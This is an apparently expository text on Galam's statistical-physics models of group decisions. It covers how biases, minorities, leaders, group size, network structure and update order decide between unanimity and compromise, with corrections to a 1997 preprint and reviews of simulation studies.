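- each camp follows its own bias: −γ + (N/2)(1 + a)b

The unanimous yes always beats the unanimous no, and it beats the compromise if γ exceeds ab. This condition depends on the no camp's bias but not on the stronger bias, b, because the yes camp says yes in both states and only the no camp has to give something up.

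With b = 8 and a = 0.5 in the committee of ten, unanimous yes scores 65, unanimous no 25 and the split 55, so unanimous yes is the best state even though b is well above γ. But if the members start by following their own biases, each no-leaning member feels a net pull of 1 towards yes from the others and a bias of 4 towards no, so the committee stays split. From that start, discussion is certain to convert the weaker camp only if that camp's bias is below 1 and the stronger camp's is above 1.

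### A minority that cares more

Let M people, fewer than half, have a bias of +b, and let the other N − M have a bias of −ab. The scores become:

- everyone says yes: γ(N − 1) + b[M − a(N − M)]
- everyone says no: γ(N − 1) − b[M − a(N − M)]
- each camp follows its own bias: γ(N − 2M)²/N − γ + b[M + a(N − M)]

Between the two unanimous states, the minority's answer has the higher score if M exceeds a(N − M). This condition compares the total bias on each side, so a small camp can outweigh a larger one if its members' biases are strong enough. A unanimous yes beats the split if nJM/(N − 1) exceeds ab, and a unanimous no beats it if nJ(N − M)/(N − 1) exceeds b. If the better of the two unanimous states does not beat the split, the split is the best state, with C = 2M − N.

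For example, three members of the committee of ten might have a bias of 4 towards yes and the other seven a bias of 1 towards no. The minority's biases total 12 and the majority's total 7. A unanimous yes scores 50, a unanimous no scores 40, and a split along the lines of their biases scores 22, so the best state is a unanimous yes, as the minority wants.

Discussion will not bring the committee to a unanimous yes if everyone starts by voting with their own bias. Each of the three members biased towards yes hears two yes votes and seven no votes, a net pull of 5 towards no, which overcomes their bias of 4. The first to reconsider switches to no, which increases the pull on the other two, and the committee ends at a unanimous no. If the biases were 8 and 2 instead, the three would keep voting yes and the vote would remain three to seven, with a score of 41. A unanimous yes would again score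 highest, at 55.

No minority in this model can convert the majority one person at a time, though a minority can resist. When the majority leans towards no and everyone starts from their own bias, each member of the majority hears at least as many no votes as yes votes from the others. That member also leans towards no, so has no reason to switch. To prevail, the minority needs an initial lead, some noise, or a general expectation that it will win. Galam's condition for the minority to prevail leaves out how any of these would come about.

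Animal experiments give some support to the idea that conviction can offset numbers. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) describes an experiment in which Couzin and colleagues trained animals to prefer either a blue or a yellow target. When the majority's preference was at least as strong as the minority's, the group was more likely to reach the majority's target. As the experimenters strengthened the minority's preference beyond the majority's, the minority gained control. Under Galam's stricter condition, three animals in ten would prevail only if their preference were more than 7/3 times as strong as that of the other seven.

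Experiments with people suggest that who is in contact with whom, which the mean-field formulas omit, can affect which option wins. Discover quotes the abstract of a study of 81 experiments in which groups of 36 people had a minute to agree on one of two options. Each person saw only the choices of their neighbours in a network. Nobody earned anything without unanimity, but some earned more from one option and some from the other. On certain networks the minority's preference consistently won. The mean-field score predicts the same winner on every network with the same n.

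### A single leader

Galam treats a leader as a minority of one, so M = 1. The state in which everyone gives the leader's answer beats the one in which everyone gives the majority's if 1 exceeds a(N − 1), meaning that the leader's bias is stronger than all the followers' biases combined. It also beats the state in which the leader stands alone if nJ/(N − 1) exceeds ab. If the followers' combined bias is stronger, everyone including the leader says no in the best state, provided that nJ exceeds b.

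Galam has in mind here a charismatic leader whose followers have only faint biases, so that a is close to zero. He suggests describing an authoritarian leader by an outside pressure H on everyone. This pressure acts on each follower directly, while a charismatic leader influences each of them only through one vote.

Suppose the leader in the committee of ten has a bias of 20 towards yes and the other nine members each have a bias of 0.8 towards no. A unanimous yes scores 57.8, compared with 54.2 when only the leader says yes and 32.2 for a unanimous no. Yet if all ten start from their own biases, each follower hears one yes and eight noes and stays at no, while the leader stays at yes. A leader with a bias below 9 would give in. As with larger minorities, the best state is the one the leader favours, but the leader cannot bring it about.

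### One or two biased people among the unbiased

If the followers have no biases, a is zero and the leader always prevails in the best state. Galam reached this result in 2025 by giving a bias to a single member of an otherwise unbiased group. The two unanimous states then differ by twice that person's bias, so any bias, however small, determines which is better. Galam describes this as a way to impose a choice on a group with little effort, but warns that the mean-field treatment removes all fluctuations that might interfere.

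Suppose that one member of a committee of ten starts with yes because of a bias, that the other nine choose by tossing coins, and that members then reconsider one at a time in random order. The nine end up at yes about 62 per cent of the time if the bias is weaker than 1, and about 64 per cent of the time if it is stronger. Without the biased member, the figure would be 50 per cent. Most of that member's influence therefore comes from casting one reliable vote, and a stronger bias adds little. If the rest of the group is already unanimous for no, the biased member either gives in or stands alone, and converts nobody. Galam found the same in a simulation on a grid, where one biased person had "zero effect" on a population that began entirely on the other side.

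Galam then added a second biased person who leans the other way. The stronger bias, h₁, is towards yes, and the weaker one, h₂, is towards no. If everyone says yes, the biases contribute h₁ − h₂ to the score. If the second person dissents, the biases contribute h₁ + h₂, but disagreeing with n contacts lowers the score by 2nJ. The group therefore follows the stronger bias unanimously if h₂ is below nJ, but the best state includes the second person's dissent if h₂ is above nJ.

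Galam warns that two opposing sides may get into a "headlong rush" to apply the stronger individual pressure. His summary of the case overlooks a limit to this race. Once both biases exceed nJ, the two biased people each follow their own bias whatever the others do, their votes cancel, and the rest of the group may choose either side. In the committee of ten with biases of 12 and 10, the score is 49 whether the other eight say yes or no. The side with fewer resources can therefore restore even odds by raising its one supporter's bias just above 9.

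The limit for two opposed people, nJ, is almost twice the limit for two equal camps, γ. A lone dissenter breaks with every contact, whereas a whole camp that dissents together keeps half the group for company. Most groups fall somewhere in between, with some unbiased members and some in opposed camps. If a share u of the group is unbiased and the rest divide equally between +b and −b, comparing scores gives a single condition for unanimity:

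γ(1 + u) > b

This condition is γ > b when nobody is unbiased and nJ > b when all but two people are unbiased. For a committee of ten with three people in each camp and four unbiased, unanimity is best up to b = 7 instead of 5. Unbiased people make agreement easier by joining whichever side is ahead and adding to the pressure on those who oppose it. Sevinchan and colleagues report that Hartnett and others found a similar effect in grid simulations, where unbiased individuals helped a group reach consensus.

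### From a split vote to a shared position

In the last step of Galam's 1997 model, every member adopts the average, C/N. This changes nothing in a unanimous group, but it moves everyone to 0 in an evenly split group and to −0.4 in the committee that divided three to seven. According to Galam, people resist adopting a view opposed to their own but will join a new common view that reflects the balance of opinion they started with. His 2008 review keeps the step, and choices there become continuous once the group has reached equilibrium.

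The step suits decisions that allow intermediate outcomes, such as a budget or a pay rise, but has no obvious meaning for a strike or a referendum. It also depends only on how many people are on each side, not on how much they care, so the three-to-seven committee moves to −0.4 whether the minority's biases are 8 or 80.

This step goes against the postulate of minimum conflict. Suppose the ten members with b = 8 move from their split to the position 0. Every product cᵢcⱼ becomes zero, the biases contribute nothing, and U falls from 75 to 0. Nobody feels any pull from colleagues, so each person's bias moves them back to their original answer. The shared position can last only if people's biases also change. Galam assumes they do, since he writes that the group creates a new "representation" (his word for a bias), but he gives no rule for the change.

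A different measure of disagreement would produce an outcome closer to a compromise. The economists' penalty, (J/2)(cᵢ − cⱼ)², agrees with Galam's product for answers of +1 and −1 but not for positions in between. For example, two people who both stand at 0 incur no penalty, although Galam's product gives them no credit for agreeing. If the ten could take any position between −1 and +1 and the economists' penalty applied, the two camps could settle b/(5J) apart. With b = 2 and J = 1, the gap would be 0.4 on a scale of length 2, and a stronger coupling would narrow it. Galam's conclusion that exchange works against compromise therefore depends on restricting people to two answers until the discussion is over.

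### Corrections to the 1997 preprint

Several conditions in the preprint of *Rational Group Decision Making* contradict the scores printed beside them. The version published in *Physica A* may differ. The table gives the conditions in the notation used above.

| Case | Preprint | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal camps, summary | exchange favours compromise | exchange favours unanimity |
| Equal camps, unequal biases: better unanimous state | no | yes |
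| Equal camps, unequal biases: unanimity is best if | γ > b | γ > ab |
| Minority prevails over majority if | M < a(N − M) | M > a(N − M) |
| Majority prevails over minority if | M > a(N − M) | M < a(N − M) |
| Leader prevails over followers if | 1/a < N − 1 | 1/a > N − 1 |
| Range of the shared position C/N | −1/N to +1/N | −1 to +1 |

In the leader case, the preprint gives the same inequality for the leader's victory and the majority's, but it is correct only for the majority's. The preprint's conditions for a unanimous group to score more than a split one are correct in both the minority and the leader cases.

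The slip in the first row is the most likely to mislead readers, because it occurs in a sentence that sums up the case. The calculation just before that sentence shows that strong exchange makes the group unanimous, and Galam writes in the conclusion that "Reducing exchanges favors compromise". The abstract of the journal version is consistent with this, since it attributes compromise to competing individual biases.

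Unanimity stays stable for biases almost twice as strong as those at which compromise becomes the best state. With the preprint's understated group field, which is γ instead of nJ for a unanimous group, unanimity would seem to break down at exactly the point where compromise becomes best.

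## What difference does the size of the group make?

Most of the conditions so far contain N, the number of people, and most of the examples set it to ten. Physicists usually remove N from their results by letting it grow without limit, which is reasonable for a piece of metal. Toral and Tessone, in *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation*, compare the roughly 10²³ atoms in such a sample with the hundreds or thousands of people in a typical social model, which rarely has more than a few million. The infinite limit also makes the mathematics cleaner, because a perfectly sharp threshold between agreement and disagreement exists only when N is infinite. In a finite system, every average changes smoothly with the noise and the coupling.

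A committee is too small for this shortcut. Chance typically unbalances the average choice by 1/√N, which is 0.32 for ten people and about three trillionths for 10²³ atoms. Galam stressed in 1997 that the group in the model is finite and that the results may depend on its particular set of biases. But in that paper's worked cases he chooses the composition himself (two equal camps, a minority of M people or a single leader) and doesn't work out how likely each composition is.

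### The accident of who is in the room

Suppose a committee's N members come at random from a large population in which half the people have a bias of +b and half have −b. The sum of the members' biases is zero on average, but it typically differs from zero by about b√N. The probability of an exact tie is 24.6 per cent for N = 10 and 8.0 per cent for N = 100, and a tie is impossible if N is odd. A committee with two equal camps, as in the previous section, is therefore unusual even when the population divides evenly.

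The scores of the two unanimous states differ by twice the sum of the members' biases, so the random draw of members favours one side. This imbalance acts like an outside pressure equal to the average bias, typically b/√N, which is 0.32b for ten people, 0.1b for a hundred and 0.01b for ten thousand. The pressure on each person weakens as the group grows, but the gap between the two scores, about 2b√N, widens. Two committees drawn from the same balanced population can easily have opposite best states just because they have different members.

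When a population leans one way, a larger group drawn from it is less likely to have a majority that leans the other way. If 55 per cent of the population leans towards yes, most members of a randomly drawn group of 11 will lean towards no 37 per cent of the time. The figure is 16 per cent for a group of 101 and less than 0.1 per cent for a group of 1,001.

*A simple model for multiple-choice collective decision making* (2014) also attributes finite-size effects to the particular draw of preferences. It finds that they shrink in proportion to 1/N and are unlikely to matter above about 100 people, unless the group is close to a transition. This rule of thumb is a better guide to the size of a majority than to its direction, because in a balanced population of any size, the draw alone determines whether a unanimous yes or a unanimous no is better.

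### Does another colleague add pressure or dilute it?

Whether a larger group finds it easier to agree depends on what happens to the coupling as people join. If everyone talks to everyone, the constant γ, which two equal camps' bias must exceed for compromise to be best, becomes

γ = NJ/2

If J stays fixed, γ grows with the group. For two equal camps with a bias of 8 and J = 1, compromise is best in a committee of ten, where γ is 5. Compromise and unanimity tie at 16 people, and unanimity is better at 20. The bias that a lone dissenter needs to hold out rises from 9 in a committee of ten to 99 in an assembly of a hundred, so any finite bias is too weak in a large enough group.

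When every atom interacts with every other, physicists avoid this by making J proportional to 1/N, because otherwise the energy per atom would grow without limit as N increases. If J = g/N for some constant g, then γ = g/2 for a group of any size, so larger groups resist compromise no more than small ones do.

The model doesn't determine whether J should stay fixed or shrink as a real group grows. A fixed J suits a show of hands, where twenty raised hands may put more pressure on a person than ten, while a shrinking J suits conversation, because talking to one colleague leaves less time for the others. *Metastable opinion dynamics with hidden preferences* takes the second approach, scaling the weights of each person's contacts to add up to 1. It describes this step as inessential to the model's qualitative behaviour. That is reasonable on its grid, where everybody has four neighbours, but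 not when comparing fully connected groups of different sizes.

The two rules give opposite results when the mix of biases in the group is left to chance. Suppose each member has a random bias of +8 (towards yes) or −8 (towards no) and starts by following it. Members then reconsider one at a time. If yes leads by D votes, each person who says no feels a pull of J(D + 1) towards yes and a bias of 8 towards no. If J(D + 1) is above 8, the whole group ends at yes. If it is below 8, nobody changes their vote.

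| People | Chance that the biases tie | Chance of ending unanimous, J = 1 | Chance of ending unanimous, J = 10/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.6% | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 48% | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 82% | practically zero |

If J is fixed, the accidental lead of about √N votes outweighs any bias once the group is large enough, so large assemblies become unanimous where small committees stay divided. If J is proportional to 1/N, the same lead has less influence in larger groups, and large assemblies stay divided. An experiment could distinguish between these cases by varying group size while keeping the strength of members' convictions the same.

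### Can adding people bring back compromise?

In his 2008 review, Galam claims that enlarging a group can move it away from unanimity. One diagram shows a noisy group that has become polarized, in the old sense of leaning heavily to one side. According to the caption, adding members while the coupling and the noise stay the same "can turn back" the collective choice to C = 0. Galam gives no derivation, but the claim can be tested with the mean-field score.

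Take an unbiased group that follows the logit rule at temperature T. In the long run, the probability of any particular list of answers is proportional to e^(U/2T), which favours lopsided lists. But there are many more ways to produce an even split than a lopsided one. Near C = 0, the number of lists falls off roughly as e^(−C²/2N), while the score contributes a factor of e^(γC²/2NT). The two cancel when T equals γ, so the threshold is

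T = γ = nJN/(2(N − 1))

Lopsided results are the most likely below this temperature, and even splits are the most likely above it. For a very large group with a fixed number of contacts, the threshold becomes nJ/2, the value found earlier from the economists' equation. (Physicists usually define temperature as twice the T used here, so in their units the threshold for a finite group is nJN/(N − 1).)

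The effect of adding people now depends on whether they also add contacts. The table gives the threshold for J = 1.

| People | Four contacts each | Everyone in contact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 5 |
| 100 | 2.02 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 500 |

If each person keeps four contacts, the threshold falls as the group grows, and Galam's claim can be right. T = 2.1 is just below the threshold for a group of ten and just above the threshold for a group of a hundred. The expected size of the average choice, ignoring its direction, is about 0.53 for ten people and about a quarter for a hundred. It would be zero in an infinite group.

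The effect occurs only in a narrow range of noise, though. The smallest group in which everyone can have n contacts has n + 1 members, and its threshold is (n + 1)J/2. Only temperatures between nJ/2 and (n + 1)J/2 can therefore put a small group below its threshold and a large one above it. This range is 2J to 2.5J with four contacts and 10J to 10.5J with twenty. Some of the decline would also occur without any threshold, because chance alone makes small groups lopsided. If ten people choose between +1 and −1 by tossing coins, their average choice is typically about 0.25 from zero, compared with about 0.08 for a hundred people.

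If everyone talks to everyone and J is fixed, the threshold rises with N and the claim fails. *Model of human collective decision-making in complex environments* (2015) has the same dependence on N in its equations for a fully connected group, where the pull on each member is proportional to the group's size. A committee of ten that is too noisy to agree would agree if it grew large enough. This case is relevant to juries, which Galam's review mentions among the applications, because jurors all talk to one another.

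The 1991 paper by Galam and Moscovici describes another way to reach the same outcome. Its abstract mentions only the effects of interaction and of differences between members, not group size. A larger group may well return to compromise if newcomers bring more varied biases, but this would be due to the variety rather than the number of people. The abstract of their sequel on power, *Towards a theory of collective phenomena II* (Galam and Moscovici, 1994), does mention size, but as something that reduces the complexity of the organisation a group needs to sustain its internal conflicts.

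### Thresholds that blur or move

In any real group, the change at the temperature threshold is gradual. In the group of ten with four contacts each, an even split becomes the single most likely result at T = 2.44, whereas the formula gives 2.22. For a hundred people, the two figures are 2.04 and 2.02. Near the threshold, the group of ten is also almost as likely to divide eight to two as five to five, so a handful of meetings would reveal little about whether it was above or below the threshold.

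Toral and Tessone measured the effect of population size in a version of Galam's majority-rule model where ties in the discussion groups go to one favoured opinion. With discussion groups of up to five people, the favoured opinion should take over an infinite population if it starts with more than about 35 per cent support, and die out if it starts with less. In a finite population of N people, the outcome is uncertain within a margin of about 1/√N around that threshold. According to the curve they fitted to their simulations, a favoured opinion that starts two percentage points below the threshold still wins about 22 per cent of the time among 1,000 people, but practically never among a million.

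As a group grows, its threshold can move as well as sharpen. When Toral and Tessone placed people at fixed sites on a grid and let them discuss only with those nearby, the support that the favoured opinion needed to win fell roughly as N to the power −0.48, where N is the population size. Multiplying the population by a hundred divided the threshold by about nine. In the infinite limit the threshold is zero, so the favoured opinion would seem always to win, however few people hold it at first. Toral and Tessone call that conclusion misleading because every population of realistic size has a definite threshold, and the same initial support can lead to opposite results in a small town and a large city.

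### How long a majority lasts

An unbiased group that has become unanimous stays unanimous forever only at zero temperature. At any higher temperature, enough members of a finite group will eventually act against the net influence on them at about the same time to switch the majority to the other side. The majority is therefore temporary, though it may last longer than its members' lifetimes.

In the mean-field treatment, a reversal has to pass through an even split, so the wait for one depends on how rare even splits are. At T = nJ/4, where about 98 per cent of a large group agree, each additional person multiplies the typical wait by about 1.39. Ten more people multiply it by about 26, and a hundred more by about 10¹⁴. These estimates come from comparing the probability of that level of agreement with the probability of an even split. If everyone is in contact and J is fixed, the wait grows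 faster because each newcomer also strengthens the pull on everyone else, and at low temperature the logarithm of the wait grows as N².

Toral and Tessone simulated a different model, due to Kuperman and Zanette, in which a randomly chosen person at each step adopts the majority view of their contacts and then, with a small probability, picks an answer at random. The population stays near unanimity on one side for long periods, then jumps suddenly to the other. The average time between jumps grows exponentially with the number of people, so agreement in a large population can last almost indefinitely. By contrast, the time to reach consensus in the majority-rule model with random meetings grows only as the logarithm of the population.

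The waiting time also affects how a group responds to outside influence. Toral and Tessone added an advertiser who pushes weakly towards yes and then towards no in a regular cycle of 128 time steps. Among populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 people, the population of 100 followed the advertiser best. The population of 10 reversed at random too often to follow the advertiser closely, while the population of 1,000 seldom reversed before the advertiser had changed direction. The response is strongest when the natural waiting time is about half the advertiser's cycle, so a slower campaign would suit a larger population.

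Exponential growth with the number of people is not universal. *Metastable opinion dynamics with hidden preferences* gives exact results for a square grid in the limit of low noise, where one strip of people privately prefers yes, another prefers no, and neutral people fill the space between them. The wait depends exponentially on a barrier, the amount of score that the population has to give up on the way to a better state. In the units used here, with private biases of strength 1 and strips more than 2J people wide, the barrier is

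8J² + 4J − 2

This expression does not depend on the size of the grid. With J = 2, a unanimous population's score must fall by 38 units before the population can split according to its members' private preferences, whether it has a thousand members or a million. A small patch of dissent can form anywhere within the right strip and then grow by itself, so the split can start without half the population wavering.

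When the coupling is strong relative to the width of the grid, the group moves from unanimity for the less popular answer to unanimity for the more popular one. For a grid with L people on each side, the barrier to this change is then 2(L + 1)(2J − 1). The barrier grows with the side of the grid, so quadrupling the number of people only about doubles it, whereas in the mean-field treatment with a fixed number of contacts it would about quadruple.

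Theory and simulation are harder to compare when a group takes a long time to reach equilibrium. In *Consensus decision making on a complete graph*, Sarkanych, Sevinchan and colleagues (2024) simulated 10,000 people who all respond to one another, some unbiased and the rest leaning one way or the other. In one set of runs, the biased people divided 60 to 40, and the smaller camp had the stronger bias. The theory for an infinite group in equilibrium predicted that this minority would prevail at low noise. Starting from an even split of opinion, most runs instead settled on the majority's answer and stayed there.

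Sarkanych and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the starting point and the finite size of the group. The starting point seems the better explanation. When everyone responds to everyone, a larger group should take longer to leave an inferior state, so simulating a million people would probably make the discrepancy last longer.

### Exact best states for networks of voters

The formulas for γ leave out who talks to whom. Finding the best state on a network of 180 people means searching among about 10⁵⁴ possible lists of answers. Romero (2026), in *Conviction versus Conformity in a Random-Field Ising Electorate*, used optimisation software that can prove no better list exists, and found exact best states for networks of up to 180 voters, except for some of the densest networks with many conflicting ties. For networks of 360 and 720 voters, Romero used a heuristic search, which had found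 the proven best state in 2,877 of 2,880 tests on networks of 180.

The voters' biases come partly from data. Romero took their relative strengths from estimates of how party identification affected votes in twelve US presidential elections, and the share of each type of voter from a 2020 election survey. Strong partisans have a bias of about 1.7 towards their party, weak partisans 1.1 and independents who lean towards a party 1.3. The bias is zero or close to it for 24 per cent of voters.

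The social side of the model is much more stylised. Romero assigned a coupling of 0.55 to household ties, 0.40 to neighbours, 0.25 to online friends and 0.10 to weak ties, but these values and the frequency of each type were assumed rather than measured. The networks are artificial. A few voters are well connected, but nobody has more than 20 contacts. Biases are independent of the network, so friends are no more likely than strangers to support the same party. A chosen share of ties, placed at random, is antagonistic and has a negative J.

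Romero then multiplied all the biases by a common factor and looked for the crossover, the factor at which biases and ties contribute equally to the score of the best state. With 90 voters and 5 per cent of ties antagonistic, the crossover was 0.455 when voters had 3.8 contacts on average and 1.53 when they had 12.4, so about three times as many contacts required biases about three times as strong. In networks with few antagonistic ties, people also change their votes roughly at the crossover. At first, about 30 voters per network voted against their own party under social pressure, and half of them had returned to it by the time the factor reached 0.93 of the crossover.

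These figures agree well with the condition for two equal camps, in which compromise overtakes unanimity when the bias equals γ. The average coupling in Romero's networks is 0.31 and the average strength of bias is 1.10. If each antagonistic tie cancels a cooperative one, making 5 per cent of ties antagonistic reduces γ by 10 per cent. Dividing this reduced γ by the average bias predicts crossovers of 0.48 and 1.57. The mean-field constant is therefore a rough guide even on sparse networks, provided that most ties are cooperative. When half the ties are antagonistic, the same increase in contacts raises the crossover only from 0.39 to 0.76, because many of the new ties have opposite effects.

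The crossover did not become sharper in larger networks. With 20 per cent of ties antagonistic, biases had to become two to three times as strong for their share of the total contribution to rise from a quarter to three quarters, in networks of both 45 and 180 voters. Heuristic results for up to 720 voters showed no narrowing either. The mean-field treatment instead predicts a sudden collapse, in which the strongest partisans on the losing side defect first, weakening the pull on the others until they defect too. In the networks, voters have different numbers of contacts and different neighbours, so they defect at different points. Romero notes that the vote itself could still have a sharp transition, since the contributions to the score could change smoothly across it.

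Romero's results also show the effect of a group's chance composition. When biases were weak, only 5 per cent of ties were antagonistic and voters had about 8 or 12 contacts each, the best state was close to unanimous, and its direction matched the sign of the summed biases in 93 to 100 per cent of networks. Romero points out that part of this is automatic, because a nearly unanimous group scores higher on the side with the larger total bias. When half or more of the ties were antagonistic, the best state had no clear majority, and its slight lean matched the summed biases only about half the time.

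The summed biases of 90 voters often favour a different party from the population they are drawn from. Romero's distribution leans towards one party by only 0.04 per voter, so the expected total for a network of 90 is 3.6, but random variation typically moves the total by about 12. Roughly four networks in ten should therefore lean towards the other party, and with weak biases and mostly cooperative ties, their best state would be a near-unanimous vote for it. A network would need about 4,000 voters for its summed biases to favour the same party as the population in 98 per cent of draws.

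## Do people who talk only to their neighbours reach agreement?

Romero's software finds the best state of a network, but people have to reach it by changing their opinions one at a time, knowing only what a few contacts think. Physicists study this process on a square grid, where each person's four contacts are the people above, below, left and right. Galam uses the same grid in his simulations. Neighbours on the grid represent people who talk to each other, wherever they live.

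At zero temperature, a person without a bias adopts the majority view of their four contacts. The contacts' choices add up to −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, so the effect of a bias grows in steps. With J = 1, a bias weaker than 2 only decides ties. A bias between 2 and 4 also outweighs a three-to-one majority, and a bias above 4 outweighs all four contacts together.

If everyone starts by tossing a coin, 37.5 per cent of people have two contacts on each side, so the model needs a rule for ties. Under the Glauber rule, a tied person switches with probability one half. Under the Metropolis rule, a tied person always switches, as Galam (2026) states in *Two stroke Pumping Technique for Many-Body Systems*. Galam (2024), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking, Group Decision Making and Beyond 1*, calls the two rules identical at zero temperature, but this is true only for people who don't face a tie. Galam (2026)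 also recalls earlier work with Martins on groups of five, in which the two rules gave different critical temperatures.

The grid also needs a rule for its edges. With open edges, people on the border have three contacts and those in the corners have two. With periodic edges, the left side connects to the right and the top to the bottom, so everyone has four.

### Why a straight boundary cannot move

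Suppose that the upper part of a grid says yes (+) and the lower part says no (−).

```
Straight boundary        Boundary with a step

+ + + + + +              + + + + + +
+ + + + + +              + + + + + +
− − − − − −              + + + − − −
− − − − − −              − − − − − −
```

In the drawing on the left, each yes person on the boundary has three yes neighbours (above, left and right) and one no neighbour below. Most of their neighbours agree with them, so they don't switch, and the same is true of the no people facing them. At an open edge the majority is two to one. The boundary could move only if somebody switched against a balance of 2J, which never happens at zero temperature.

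In the drawing on the right, the last yes person in the third row has two neighbours who agree and two who disagree, and so does the no person next to them. Either can switch without changing the number of disagreements between neighbours, and the switch moves the step one place along the row. The step wanders back and forth until it reaches the edge and disappears, leaving the boundary straight again.

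Any block of people surrounded by the other side wears away from its corners, because the people there face ties. The only stable divisions are stripes that run right across the grid and are at least two people wide, because everyone in a single row would have two allies and two opponents.

A striped population is divided but has little conflict. On an open grid of 30 by 30 people with one straight boundary, only 30 of the 1,740 pairs in contact disagree. With J = 1 the score is 1,680, against 1,740 for unanimity. The mean-field formula, which does not account for who talks to whom, gives an even split on this grid a score of about −2.

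### How often a grid freezes into stripes

Spirin, Krapivsky and Redner (2001), in *Freezing in Ising Ferromagnets*, simulated balanced populations on grids of up to 512 by 512 people with periodic edges. They used at least 100,000 starting patterns for each size, and people whose neighbours were evenly split chose by coin toss. About a third of the runs froze into stripes and the rest became unanimous. The share of stripes did not vanish as the grid grew, so they are not limited to small populations. An earlier paper by Spirin and colleagues had put the share at about a quarter.

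Barros, Krapivsky and Redner (2009), in *Freezing into Stripe States in Two-Dimensional Ferromagnets*, explained the figure. Soon after the start, people have formed domains that are much larger than one person but much smaller than the grid. From then on the boundaries only become smoother, so the way the domains connect no longer changes. If a domain already crosses the grid from top to bottom and none crosses from side to side, the population must end in vertical stripes. Percolation theory, which studies when random patches link up, gives the probability of such crossings. For a square grid with open edges, the probability of stripes is

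1/2 − (√3/2π) ln(27/16) = 0.3558

and for periodic edges it is 0.3388. Barros and colleagues derived these values by argument, not by a complete proof, and checked them with 20,000 runs for each shape of grid. On grids 256 people high, the pattern after 200 rounds already revealed the type of final state in more than 99.8 per cent of runs.

Godrèche and Pleimling (2018), in *Freezing in stripe states for kinetic Ising models*, confirmed the figure for periodic edges with 6.4 million runs on grids between 4 and 90 people wide. They let people whose neighbours were evenly split toss a coin, whereas Barros and colleagues made them switch every time. The close match between the results suggests that the tie rule hardly affects the frequency of stripes when people reconsider in random order.

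The number of contacts alone does not determine whether unbiased people agree.

| Arrangement | Contacts per person | Runs that end in unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | all |
| Square grid, open edges | 4, fewer at the edges | 64% |
| Square grid, periodic edges | 4 | 66% |
| Cube, 30 people along each side | 6 | about 0.1% |
| Everyone in contact | N − 1 | all |

In the mean-field treatment, agreement is more robust when each person has six contacts instead of four. But when people are arranged in a cubic grid, where each has six neighbours, they almost never reach agreement. Spirin and colleagues found that opinions in most large cubic grids never settle either, because some people's neighbours remain evenly split and those people keep changing their minds.

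The outcome also depends on the shape of the grid. On grids nine times as long as they were wide, about 70 per cent of runs ended with four or six stripes. *Fate of Ising ferromagnets and antiferromagnets by zero-temperature Glauber dynamics* (2017) reports stripes on several other regular patterns of contacts, and how often they appear again depends on the shape. When everyone has an odd number of contacts, as in a honeycomb, ties cannot occur and small groups of dissenters survive easily. According to Spirin and colleagues, such populations always freeze with a mixture of opinions.

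Godrèche and Pleimling also tried one-way influence. Each person paid attention only to the neighbours above and to the right, and switched only if both held the opposite opinion. About 63 per cent of runs still became unanimous, but some of the others froze into diagonal stripes, which would not have lasted under mutual influence.

These frequencies are for populations that start evenly divided. If one side has a lead, it is more likely to win, and on a very large grid any fixed lead is decisive. On smaller grids the minority can still win, and Spirin and colleagues found that its chance depends on the width of the grid multiplied by the lead raised to the power 1.5. A lead of 6 percentage points on a grid 30 wide therefore leaves the minority about the same chance as a lead of 1.3 points on a grid 300 wide.

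### The order in which people reconsider

Galam argued in 2024 that a social model should keep the influence of the starting pattern and the order of updating, because a community's history and its customary way of exchanging views help determine its final state. Physicists usually try to remove both influences, along with that of sample size.

He compared four orders of updating:

- **Random:** in each round, everyone reconsiders once, in random order.
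- **Sequential:** people reconsider one after another along the grid, in the same order every round.
- **Simultaneous:** everyone looks at their neighbours and then all switch at once.
- **Checkerboard:** the people on the black squares of an imagined chessboard reconsider together, then those on the white squares.

Checkerboard updating behaves like reconsidering one at a time, even though everyone on squares of one colour reconsiders at once. People on squares of the same colour are never neighbours, so no one's switch affects anyone else who is deciding at that moment.

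The main simulations had 900 people on a 30 by 30 grid, with no biases, and 450 of them said yes at the start. Galam identifies each starting pattern by the seed number that generated it. For populations that stayed split, the table shows how many people said yes, calculated from the average choices he reports.

| Seed | Random, periodic edges | Random, open edges | Sequential, periodic edges | Checkerboard, periodic edges | Checkerboard, open edges |
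|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | all no | all yes | all yes | all no | all no |
| 70 | all yes | not run | all no | split, 564 yes | all yes |
| 50 | all no | not run | split, 492 yes | split, 514 yes | split, 510 yes |
| 40 | split, 420 yes | split, 210 yes | not run | not run | not run |
| 90 | split, 570 yes | not run | not run | not run | not run |

Galam also ran seeds 10 and 70 with simultaneous updating. Within about ten rounds, both populations were alternating between two fixed patterns, with most people dissatisfied in each.

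The starting patterns matter, because all five contain the same number of yes votes but do not all end the same way. Two of the five random runs with periodic edges ended in stripes, which fits the known frequency of about one in three.

The comparison between orders of updating is weaker evidence, because random updating can give different results from the same start. Ye, Machta and colleagues (2013), in *Nature vs. Nurture*, measured this with "twins", pairs of populations that start with identical choices but whose members reconsider them in different random orders. They ran 30,000 pairs for each of 21 grid sizes. By their fitted formula, the average overlap between the twins' final states is 0.81 × L^−0.46, where L is the width of the grid. For a grid 30 wide, the overlap is 0.17, which means about 58 per cent of people end with the same choice in both twins, compared with 50 per cent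 by chance.

Two random runs from seed 10 could therefore easily finish on opposite sides. Galam's random run ends at no and his sequential run at yes, but the difference may be due to the sequential method or simply to a different order. Galam is right that the order affects the result, but one run per method cannot show that a method favours unanimity or division. Only the failure of simultaneous updating has a clear cause, the same one that makes the two sides of an evenly split committee swap opinions for ever.

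In *Nature vs. Nurture*, Wang, Gheissari and colleagues (2019) extended the twin test to populations in which the strength of influence varies from pair to pair. The twins first drifted apart and then came back together, completely in some arrangements and only partly in others. So how much the starting pattern determines the outcome depends on the network.

Random updating took between about 90 and 750 rounds to reach unanimity from seeds 10, 50 and 70, while the sequential and checkerboard runs settled within about 20. Random updating is slower because a step in a boundary wanders back and forth, taking on the order of 30² = 900 rounds to cross the grid. When people update in a fixed order and always switch when tied, the step moves in one direction, by one place per round under sequential updating and two under checkerboard updating.

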